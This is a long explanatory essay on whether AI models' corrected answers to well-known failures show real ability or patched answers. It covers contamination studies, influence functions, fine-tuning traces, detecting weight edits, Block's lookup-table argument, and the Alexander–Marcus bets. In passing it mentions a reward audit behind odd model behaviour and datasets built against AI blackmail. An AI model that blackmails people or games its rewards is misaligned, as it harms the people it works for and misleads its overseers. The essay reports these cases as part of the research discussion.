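Nezhurina and colleagues also have some of the best evidence that a model can do better on a famous question than on a fresh one. They released the Alice puzzle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June and solved nearly every version of it, including versions with Bob in place of Alice. But it did badly on a similar puzzle that featured both Alice and Bob, which the researchers had not yet released.

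They suspected that the original puzzle was in the model's training data, and tested whether this could produce the same pattern. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored close to zero, on examples generated from the original puzzle and mixed with ordinary instructions. Afterwards it solved most versions of the original and the versions with Bob, but still did badly on the puzzle with both characters.

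The experiment shows that training on a puzzle can produce this kind of gap, but not that this happened to Claude. Only about a month separated the two releases, which left little time for the puzzle to enter the training data. The unpublished puzzle may also have been harder, since older models' scores changed on it too. A stronger comparison would measure how much the gap between the two puzzles had grown since the previous Claude model.

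The researchers later had to replace both puzzles because, by the time they tested reasoning models, the questions had been public long enough to appear in training data. DeepSeek R1 solved one of the new puzzles, about Alice's friends, 59% of the time, though its success rate varied widely with the numbers used in the puzzle. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning solved it 0.3% of the time, even though it scored 94% on a well-known test of competition maths.

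### Questions chosen because models fail them

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a test built around the same kind of mistake, on which models score much lower. Each of its 1,145 questions asks for help with a plan that can't work, such as filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and includes figures that invite a calculation. To pass, a model must point out the problem and not carry on with the plan. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, did this 54.8% of the time. Eight of the others scored below 30%.

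These scores don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers selected questions that a strong model had failed. If that model easily spotted the problem in a question, they had software rewrite the question to hide the problem better. If a tester used these questions as variants of the famous car-wash question, the original would probably look much easier than the variants, even if nobody had patched the answer to it.

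As with Scott Alexander's retests of GPT-3, this kind of selection can also create false gains, because a different model may do better on the chosen questions without having learned anything.

A model can detect the problem and still fail one of these questions. GLM-5.1 detected the problem but went along with the plan in 44% of all cases. Models could often supply the relevant facts when the researchers asked about them without the original task. As with Jo's follow-up question about the car, the models needed to apply information they already had.

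### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google measured how consistently models answer easy questions. Their test contains 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The questions cover tasks such as counting objects, reading charts and following simple rules. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times.

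The usual measure is the share of single tries that are right. Kelly and colleagues add a stricter one. If a model gets a question right $c$ times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all right is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

This is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

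The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

A gap like this doesn't reveal a patch. If a model is right 99% of the time on every question, and each try is independent, it will get all 16 answers right with probability

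$$0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$$

Its score would fall from 99% to about 85% even though it was equally good at every question. The top five models averaged about 97% on single tries, and the same calculation would give them only about 60%. They did much better because their mistakes were concentrated in a few questions, which they often got wrong repeatedly.

Those mistakes also show how uneven unpatched models can be. The researchers wrote new questions for the test, so none of the originals was famous. In most of the families where the 12 best models made any mistakes, they made them all on just one of the four questions. In one family about positions in space, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers.

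However, models did no better on the original question than on its variants. The original was the question they failed most in about a quarter of the families with mistakes, the rate expected by chance for one question in four. If developers had patched the originals, models would have failed them much less often than the variants. A tester with many famous questions could look for this difference.

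Some mistakes were closer to the behaviour of a lookup table. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle even though the researchers had changed an important detail, or it accepted a false premise. The figure is approximate because another model classified the mistakes. This result suggests another useful kind of variant, a question worded much like a famous one but with a different correct answer.

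Like SaliTrap, this test contains only questions that some model had failed, so its scores don't describe everyday use. But most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. The test may become more useful for detecting patches, because Kelly and colleagues have published 112 of the questions and kept the other 432 private. If future models improve much more on the published questions than on the private ones, training on the published questions will be a likely reason.

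### Letter counting

The evidence about "strawberry" is weaker than the evidence about the car wash. The reporters who compared "strawberry" with "cranberry" used the ordinary ChatGPT product, so they couldn't keep the version or the settings constant, and they had no scores for the two words from before OpenAI's announcement.

The amount of reasoning may matter a lot here. Kelly and colleagues' group of maths and symbol questions includes tasks such as reversing and editing strings of text, which also depend on spelling. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on this group under the strict measure with high reasoning effort, and 55.1% with low effort. Smaller models also made careless slips in simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 such failures, the model worked out the right result but gave a different final answer.

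Letter counting is easy to test well because a short program can choose hundreds of words and count their letters without mistakes. The tester should include equal numbers of words with one, two and three "r"s, so that a model that always answers "three" gets only a third right. The list should also contain common and rare words of similar length, because a model may know the spelling of common words better. The matched questions could ask for a word's fifth letter, a task that also depends on spelling but has attracted less attention.

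### How many famous questions are enough?

Asking a model one famous question thousands of times can show very precisely that it now gets the answer right, but not that the improvement is unusual. In an invented example, the old version of a model gets 15 of 50 unpublished variants of the question right. The new version gets the same 15 right and 11 more, or 31% of the 35 that the old version got wrong.

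Suppose the famous question has gone from always wrong to always right, as have about 31% of the failed variants. If the famous question was no different from those variants, it had the same chance of making that jump, so the jump alone doesn't show that it was patched. Such jumps are plausible because 38 of the 53 models in Opper's test gave the same answer all ten times.

A tester can get much stronger evidence by using several unrelated failures, each with its own variants. If five famous questions all go from wrong to right while only 31% of the failed variants do, the probability of that happening by chance is

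$$0.31^5 \approx 0.003$$

or about 1 in 350. This assumes that the five results are independent, which may not be quite true of questions put to the same model.

It takes a larger test to tell whether a correction raised scores on the variants more than on the matched questions. When scores are near the middle of the range, the difference between the two gains has a margin of error of about 27 points with 50 questions in each group and about 10 points with 400.

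Even a clear result doesn't establish the cause. A developer may have deliberately trained the model on the famous question, or the training data may have included web pages that discussed it. Only the first is a correction, but both could produce the same answers. Neither Li and colleagues nor Nezhurina and colleagues had access to the training data of the commercial models they tested, so they could only infer what it contained. To learn more, an investigator would need the model's weights or the developer's training records.

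## What do the weights and training records reveal?

A model's weights can sometimes show whether it works an answer out or recalls it, and its training records can show whether anyone corrected that answer. Neither reliably shows which other answers the correction changed, so an investigator with full access would still have to test the model on new questions. Most methods for examining weights have also been easier to check on small models than on commercial ones.

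### A lookup table that turned into a rule

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that switched from memorizing answers to using a rule. The network was a transformer, like those behind language models, but with only one layer. The researchers trained it to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 makes 37, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call a delayed jump like this grokking.

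By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and combines the angles, using five different speeds of rotation. To choose an answer to $a + b$, it gives each candidate $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the importance of each speed. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. One speed wouldn't be enough, because with $k = 14$ an answer that is wrong by 8 still gets 0.998. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong one scores about 1.4.

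The researchers checked this explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five speeds, but the network did slightly better when they removed everything else. A memorised table doesn't depend on a few speeds, so they could track memorisation and the rule separately during training. They measured the strength of memorisation by testing the network on the training pairs without the five speeds, and the strength of the rule by testing it with only those speeds.

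| Passes through the data | Errors on training pairs | Errors on unseen pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Fall | Stay high | Memorises the training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stay low | Stay high | Builds the rule and relies on it more |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stay low | Suddenly fall | Loses the memorised answers |

The network's method changed over 8,000 training passes, but someone who only asked it questions would have noticed almost nothing. It had already learned the rule before its accuracy jumped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports that the memorised answers had been interfering with the rule. Weight decay, a setting that constantly pushes weights towards zero, made those answers fade because the rule needed smaller weights than they did. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched from memorised answers to the rule.

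A large model might likewise hold a stored answer about "strawberry" alongside a half-learned way of counting letters, but finding that out would be much harder. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to decode one tiny network, and their two measures apply only to this kind of addition. Large models have many more mechanisms and use them for harder tasks. The delay didn't always occur, either, since networks trained on more of the pairs improved on training and unseen pairs together.

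### Tracing an answer back to its training data

An investigator can also start from the training examples. The ideal test would be to remove one example, train the model again and see whether its answer changes, but this would be far too expensive to repeat for millions of examples. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. For a training example $z$ and an answer $q$, the score is

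$$I(z, q) = g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

Here $g_q$ and $g_z$ are the gradients of the model's error on the answer and on the example. The score is positive if the same changes to the weights reduce both errors. $H$ describes how sharply the error on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Dividing by $H$ gives more credit to examples that affect weights the other data hardly constrain. Suppose a model has two weights, $g_q$ is $(1, 1)$, and the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second. An example with the gradient $(2, 0)$ scores 0.5, while one with $(0, 2)$ scores 2.

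Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found a faster way to approximate $H$ and used it on models with up to 52 billion weights. A score of 1 means adding another copy of the passage to the training data would make the whole answer about 2.7 times as likely. In the eight cases they plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1. A typical answer therefore depended on a great many passages, although some mattered much more than others. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence.

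Smaller models depended more on matching words. One answer was a joke in which Justin Bieber, as prime minister of Canada, makes Nickelback the official government band. For a model with 810 million weights, a passage about Nickelback's Grammy nomination scored 2.57, enough to make the joke about 13 times as likely. For the largest model, the top passages included political satire and parodies of public figures, and the one the researchers printed scored only 0.096.

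A patch and a general correction should differ in which training examples influence the model's answer. If the model has memorised the answer about "strawberry", a few near-copies of the question should account for much of the influence. If it has learned to count letters, many examples, such as spelling exercises and word games, should each contribute a little.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast between facts and mathematics in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They scored five million training documents for their influence on two Cohere models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. For the model with 7 billion weights, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the model with 35 billion, the figures were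 30% and zero.

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to some of the steps in the training data, but in less influential documents. The most influential documents often explained a method. When the larger model calculated the slope of a line, its 100 most influential documents always included at least one with the formula or code for doing so. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers.

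However, Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the original training data and left out the fine-tuning data, where a developer would probably put corrections. An important example could have been in the data they didn't search.

### How far to trust influence scores

Retraining a small model takes little compute, so researchers can use it to test whether the scores are right. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 English grammatical constructions, such as the use of "themselves" rather than "herself" in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". They set aside sentences that contained the construction itself, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest and trained the models again. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 points more than when they removed similar sentences at random. An ability can therefore depend heavily on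 examples that don't look like the test question, and an investigator who searched only for near-copies would miss them.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether influence functions could find training examples already known to be important. The researchers trained models with and without sentences about particular facts or points of grammar, then studied the questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the best method's top ten results contained the relevant construction, compared with at most 35% for facts.

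For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned both of its subjects, such as Paris and France. Another 66% mentioned just one. Some of these may have helped the model, but an investigator could not use them to find where it had learned the fact. An ordinary search for matching words did better than influence functions on sentences like "The boy hurt himself" and made no mistakes in its top ten results. The models were small, and the researchers trained each one only once.

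Fine-tuning may be harder to trace. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating $H$, uncertainty over whether fine-tuning has run to completion, and the weak connection between changes in weights and in behaviour. Ruis and colleagues had a better result with a model of 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on reasoning and reading tasks. Removing the most influential examples and repeating the training lowered its accuracy more than removing random ones.

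A patch may also involve many near-copies of the same example, which can hide memorisation. If the training data contain 100 versions of the strawberry question, removing any one may change nothing, so each could get a low score even though the model has memorised the answer. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) warns that near-duplicates can distort a common measure of memorisation, which is based on how much training on an example helps the model with that same example. An investigator should therefore group the copies and test the effect of removing them all.

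### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

An investigator who has the weights from before and after a correction can compare them without seeing the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave both versions of a model 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. They recorded the numbers in a middle layer for the first five tokens, subtracted the old model's numbers from the new model's, and averaged the differences at each position.

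The average difference often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. The researchers converted it into the words it most resembled and also added it to the model's activations as the model wrote. When they added the difference to a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cakes.

Researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion weights. GPT-5 tried to work out what each had been fine-tuned on. When it could see how activations differed between the original and fine-tuned models and ask each pair up to five questions, it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. Without the activation differences, it did so in 39% of cases, even with up to 50 questions. It found most of the specific details in 30% of cases with the differences and 1% without them.

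The traces seem to come from training on many examples that share a subject. The model can reduce its errors by keeping that subject active all the time, even when the text is about something else. Mixing in ordinary text removed most of the trace. When the researchers used as much ordinary text as narrow training text, as Slocum and colleagues had in their experiments with false facts, GPT-5 could no longer identify the subject reliably. Broad training in how to chat also left little or no trace. A strong trace is therefore good evidence of narrow training, but a developer could easily mix a few hundred corrections into a larger dataset without leaving one.

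A trace also doesn't show whether a correction is general. A difference full of words about spelling would suggest that the developer had trained the model on spelling, but it might result from training on either 10,000 copies of one question or 10,000 different questions.

### Separating recall from shared skills

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memorised text from more general abilities inside the weights. Their method depends on how much changing the weights in a particular direction raises the model's average error. If a change raises the error on one memorised text by 100 and leaves 999 others alone, the average rises by only 0.1. A change to something that all 1,000 texts use might raise each error by 1, which raises the average by 1. Directions that serve individual memorised texts therefore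 look flat when the error is averaged over many texts, while directions that many texts share look steep.

The researchers removed the flattest directions from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. To test the effect, they chose passages from its training data that the original model could recite, gave it 64 tokens of each, and checked the next 48. The share it recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Other abilities suffered much less, as the table shows.

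| Task | Score after the change, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on the names of company chief executives but hardly changed on countries' largest cities. In one arithmetic problem, the model wrote the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

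Memorisation hid a general ability more clearly in image classifiers. The researchers trained one with random labels on 10% of its pictures, so it could match those labels only by memorising them. It gave the true label for 10.5% of these pictures before the researchers removed the flat directions, and for 66.5% afterwards.

A developer could use the same idea to test whether a corrected answer survives when similar, uncorrected answers do. The uncorrected answers are needed for comparison because the model might get a fact or a sum wrong even if nobody had corrected it. Merullo and colleagues can't say why arithmetic is so fragile. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that are rarely needed for ordinary text. They also caution that memorised text may come back after further training, so the method may only suppress it.

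### Signs of a weight edit

Some weight edits leave a much more distinctive mark. ROME, one of the algorithms for changing single facts, adds a table of numbers that is the product of one column and one row. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 6 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

When ROME edits a weight matrix, every row of the change is a multiple of the same row. Someone who has the original weights can subtract them from the edited ones and see this pattern at once, and ordinary fine-tuning would hardly ever produce it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use the pattern to find which layer ROME changed, and how to use the edited weights to identify the kind of fact that was edited. MEMIT's changes are less simple, but they can't have more independent rows than there are edited facts, so 100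 edits would still stand out in a matrix with thousands of rows.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tests classifiers that separate edited facts from unedited ones, using the numbers inside the model as it processes a fact and the probabilities of its answers. The classifiers worked reliably on two models and four editing methods, even with little training data. But the investigator has to know which fact to check. The paper leaves open how to tell whether a model contains any edits at all, or how to detect an edit from the model's answers alone. Probes like the ones Slocum and colleagues used on implanted facts have a similar limit, because someone has to choose the statements to test.

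### Records that could settle a dispute

For many disputes, a developer's own records would be more useful than any of these methods. A log of which model answered each request would have shown whether Gary Smith used two versions of GPT-3 on consecutive days in 2022. The main records answer different questions:

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Log of model versions and settings | Whether the same weights produced the old and new answers |
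| History of system prompts, filters and stored answers | Whether the correction was outside the weights |
| Dated fine-tuning examples, with their sources | Whether the developer trained on the famous question or close variants |
| Changes to rewards and scoring rules | Which behaviour reinforcement learning encouraged |
| Test results from before and after | How far the developer measured the correction reaching |

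The logs have to be detailed, because a developer can change a model's weights or system prompt without changing its name. They also need dates, because a training example added before a complaint can't be a response to it.

Developers now publish some of this material, such as Anthropic's system prompts and OpenAI's instructions for Codex. Both companies have also explained particular faults in detail. OpenAI audited the rewards behind the goblins, and Anthropic compared datasets for preventing blackmail. But the companies chose which faults to describe, and their accounts don't let outsiders check whether a given question was in the training data. OLMo-2's open pretraining data can be searched this way, which allowed Merullo and colleagues to find passages the model had memorised.

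Even complete records need careful reading. A search for the exact words of a famous question would miss paraphrases, and Ruis and colleagues cite evidence that training on rephrased test questions can affect a model's scores. Finding the question doesn't prove that the correction was a patch, because the same dataset might contain counting questions about a thousand other words.

A developer could check whether a correction was a patch by combining the training records with a test of behaviour. The developer would take the weights from before the correction and repeat the fine-tuning without the famous question or its near-copies, then give the original corrected model and the retrained one the same unpublished variants. If they did equally well, the improvement on the variants didn't depend on training on the famous question. If both failed the variants and only the model that had seen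 the famous question could answer it, the correction was a patch. Each version would need several training runs because chance affects the results, but fine-tuning can take little enough compute to make this practical.

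## Does corrected performance count as genuine ability?

Corrected performance counts as genuine ability if it extends to new questions of the same kind, whether or not people taught the system its answers. People arguing about corrected models often mix up three questions: whether the system is useful, whether it has the ability its answers suggest, and whether its maker has described it fairly. The table applies these questions to four hypothetical ways of correcting a chatbot that miscounts the "r"s in "strawberry".

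| Correction, and what the company announces | Useful? | Can it count letters? | Fairly described? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saved answer, announced as a new ability to count letters | For one word | No | No |
| A saved answer, announced as a saved answer | For one word | No | Yes |
| Separate counting software, announced as a skill of the model | For any word | The whole product can, but the model can't | Only partly |
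| Training that works on new words, announced as training | For any word | Yes | Yes |

A patched answer can be useful even if the model didn't work it out. A shop's chatbot, for example, does its job when it returns a saved answer about refunds. In 2022, Gary Smith agreed that GPT-3's answers had improved, but he called its apparent intelligence an illusion because he thought contractors were supplying it.

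### A machine with a saved reply to everything

The philosopher Ned Block considered an extreme version of this worry in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

Block starts with every series of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The number of these is enormous but finite. A team of programmers picks out and records all those that read as conversations in which one side always replies sensibly. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

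This machine could keep up a sensible conversation for an hour, and a larger one could do so for a day. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply and deserve the credit for any clever pun it makes. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play chess. Behaviour alone therefore can't establish intelligence, because how a system produces the behaviour also matters.

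On Block's view, a machine whose makers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, just as a child does, however much the parents contributed. His argument counts against saved answers, but not against training itself.

### The machine is impossible, but the argument survives

The obvious objection is that nobody could build this machine. Block cites an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

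$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

The observable universe has only around $10^{80}$ atoms.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defines intelligence as sensible conversation, one imaginable exception refutes the definition. A defender who adds that an intelligent system must manage without an impossibly large store of replies has accepted Block's main point, because that is a condition on what happens inside the system.

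The objection matters much more when we ask what a test can show about a real system. Suppose a system has a trillion ($10^{12}$) saved answers, and a tester picks ten questions at random from $10^{15}$ sensible ones. The chance that the system has saved answers to all ten is $(1/1000)^{10}$, or $10^{-30}$. If it answers them all well, it must be doing something other than looking them up.

Real questions are much less varied than that, because many people ask the same ones. A fairly small table could cover a large share of them, including every famous puzzle. Block suggests that a machine could match ordinary people with a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks. He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock reply. So good answers are strong evidence of ability when the questions are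 new and varied, but weak evidence when the questions are common.

### Is a taught answer the learner's own?

A reader on LessWrong rejected Smith's charge of trickery by comparing GPT-3 to a young child. The child gets a question wrong, a parent explains the right answer, and the next day the child gets it right. We wouldn't say we were really talking to the parent. Almost everything young children know comes from other people, and the same is true of a language model.

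Another reader replied that a score on questions a model has trained on is still misleading, because what matters is how the model performs in new situations. Children sometimes repeat their parents' political opinions without understanding them, and nobody takes this as proof of political talent. A third suggested asking the child a different question that needs the same knowledge. Rewording the original question might not be enough, since GPT-3 was already good with rewordings.

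These readers disagreed less than it seems. The first was right that an answer can count even if it was taught, and the others that a repeated answer may show very little. How much a taught answer shows depends largely on what the question was meant to test. A child told that Canberra is the capital of Australia knows that fact, but repeating one taught answer to a sum shows very little skill in arithmetic. Likewise, repeating a taught answer to Smith's question about the banana and the angry cat shows very little common sense.

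The comparison also assumes that the parent explained the answer. Developers can train a model on answers alone or on answers with reasons. Anthropic's experiments with advice and explained decisions suggest that this choice can greatly affect how broadly a correction generalizes.

### Skill that a developer can buy

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can make a system very good at a task even if it adapts badly to anything else. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

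His full formula averages over many tasks and ways of training. For one task that a system has learned to a given standard, its core is roughly

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution, from 0 to 1, that the training didn't supply. A model's score is this difficulty divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and practice. Suppose two models learn to count letters in new words, with a difficulty of 0.8, and both start with 2 units of relevant knowledge. The first needs 2 units of practice and scores 0.8/4 = 0.2, while the second needs 38 and scores 0.8/40 = 0.02. If the developer trains the first model on near-copies of the test questions, the difficulty might fall to 0.01 and the score to 0.0025. A patch scores close to zero on this measure because the training supplied nearly the whole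 answer.

Some critics think Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning is too narrow. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that everything we call intelligence is efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle.

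Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, is more useful for judging how well a system learns than what it has learned. Someone who needed 20 years of lessons to learn the piano can still play it. Similarly, if a model needed 10,000 examples to learn to count letters but now does it correctly in any word, it has that ability, and the developer's correction was general. The number of examples it needed is still a reason to expect trouble when it has to learn another skill.

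### Training skills in one at a time

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument about the whole industry. He describes companies that build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argues that people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use, so most of this work would be pointless if AI companies were close to a system that learned like a person. Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes much of the progress on benchmarks to billions of dollars spent on experts who write questions and answers for those particular skills.

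Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thinks this misses the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and her job contains many other small tasks that change from day to day. An employer can explain such a task to a person, but it would rarely be worth building a programme to train a model on each one.

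He considers the reply that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it at work. He accepts this for browsers and similar tools, but says most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company.

There are good reasons to doubt that the skills stay as separate as Patel suggests. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says models trained on many maths and coding puzzles learned to break problems into steps and to go back and try another approach. These strategies are useful for more than one puzzle. One of Patel's readers suggested that practice in enough different environments might itself teach a model how to learn. The experiments with varied training data support a modest version of this idea.

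Patel's evidence is also indirect. He infers what companies believe about their models from how they spend money, but companies might buy Excel training because customers want it now. His argument also doesn't imply that the trained skills are fake. A language model that can build a financial model for a company it has never seen has learned more than a patched answer. Patel's stronger point is that having many such skills is different from being able to learn the next one on the job.

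### Alexander and Marcus on published failures

Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus have argued since 2022 about what it means when a new model correctly answers questions that an old one got wrong. In *My Bet*, Alexander described a cycle in which a critic finds tasks that supposedly need real intelligence, a larger model does them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. He accepted that models might still lack some quality that people have, but thought that none of the model failures Marcus had published showed what it was.

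Marcus replied that the models now handled the specific examples better but still had the same general problems. He wanted to know whether new sentences still caused the same kinds of failure. He thought the models lacked an internal model of how the world works, and offered to bet that he and Ernest Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day.

Alexander declined, because he expected them to succeed. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he argued that such failures don't show that anything fundamental is missing. He had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Nobody would conclude from her mistakes that she lacked a part of her brain. He suggested that understanding might consist of recognising deeper and deeper patterns, in which case a model could develop it gradually as it grew.

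In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus said he had offered the failures as evidence, not proof. He put the chance that AI needed a fundamentally new approach at 90%, while Alexander's figures implied 60%. He also accepted two of Alexander's proposed bets about how the first human-level AI would be built.

GPT-4 passed 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. But Marcus had already published them, so passing them couldn't show whether the general weakness had gone away.

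In the clearest test of their disagreement, Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 in June 2022 that by June 2025 an AI image generator would correctly draw at least three of five scenes, such as an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick. The generator had ten attempts at each scene, and at least one had to be right in every detail. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the results.

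| Date | System | Scenes drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5, by Alexander's own count |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 |

The rules were lenient, since a system that draws a scene correctly 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But GPT-4o got all five right on its first try.

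In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that image generators had mastered this kind of task. The scenes had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them or on similar ones. He asked GPT-4o for five characters in a row, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed all four times. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

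GPT-4o's failure on Marcus's new request doesn't show that anyone trained it on the old ones, because the new request is much harder. It specifies five positions and at least five strange features, while most of the original scenes had only two or three unusual details. A system with a general but limited skill would also pass the easy scenes and fail the hard one. Alexander had already reported a similar failure, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. Testing Marcus's suspicion would require many unpublished scenes as easy as the original five. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander says it is trivial to show that GPT-4o succeeds on such scenes, but he links to only one example.

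The gradual rise in the table, across systems from two companies, looks more like general progress than a patch. But neither Alexander's usual test nor Marcus's can settle the argument. A model can pass Alexander's by learning the published questions, and it fails Marcus's if a determined person can find any mistakes, a standard people would fail too. A better test would measure how often each new model fails on fresh questions of the same difficulty.

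### Problems with no answer to store

By 2026, models were solving previously unsolved problems. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model had answered six or seven of ten research-level questions. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In September, Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They criticised AI companies' conduct but said that language models could now solve major open problems in many areas.

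On October 6, OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast method can guarantee even a slightly better approximation than the standard method unless P = NP. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof comes with a certificate from Lean, software that checks each logical step. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She told him that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code" and depends on a strange recursive construction.

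No lookup table of human answers could have contained this proof, because no human had found it. It also differs from the pun in Block's example, which a programmer had thought of first. The model drew on earlier mathematics, as any mathematician would, but used it to produce something new.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about more ordinary research. It contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which a leading expert could typically solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex with web search and code execution, got 49 right for less than $3 each on average. The problems covered 11 areas, and Chandra and colleagues believe that no single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

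Contributors often created these problems by taking a calculation from a recent paper and changing it so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem adapts a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Solving it requires finding the original method, changing the equations and solving the new ones numerically. GPT-6 Astra would have failed if it had only stored the published results.

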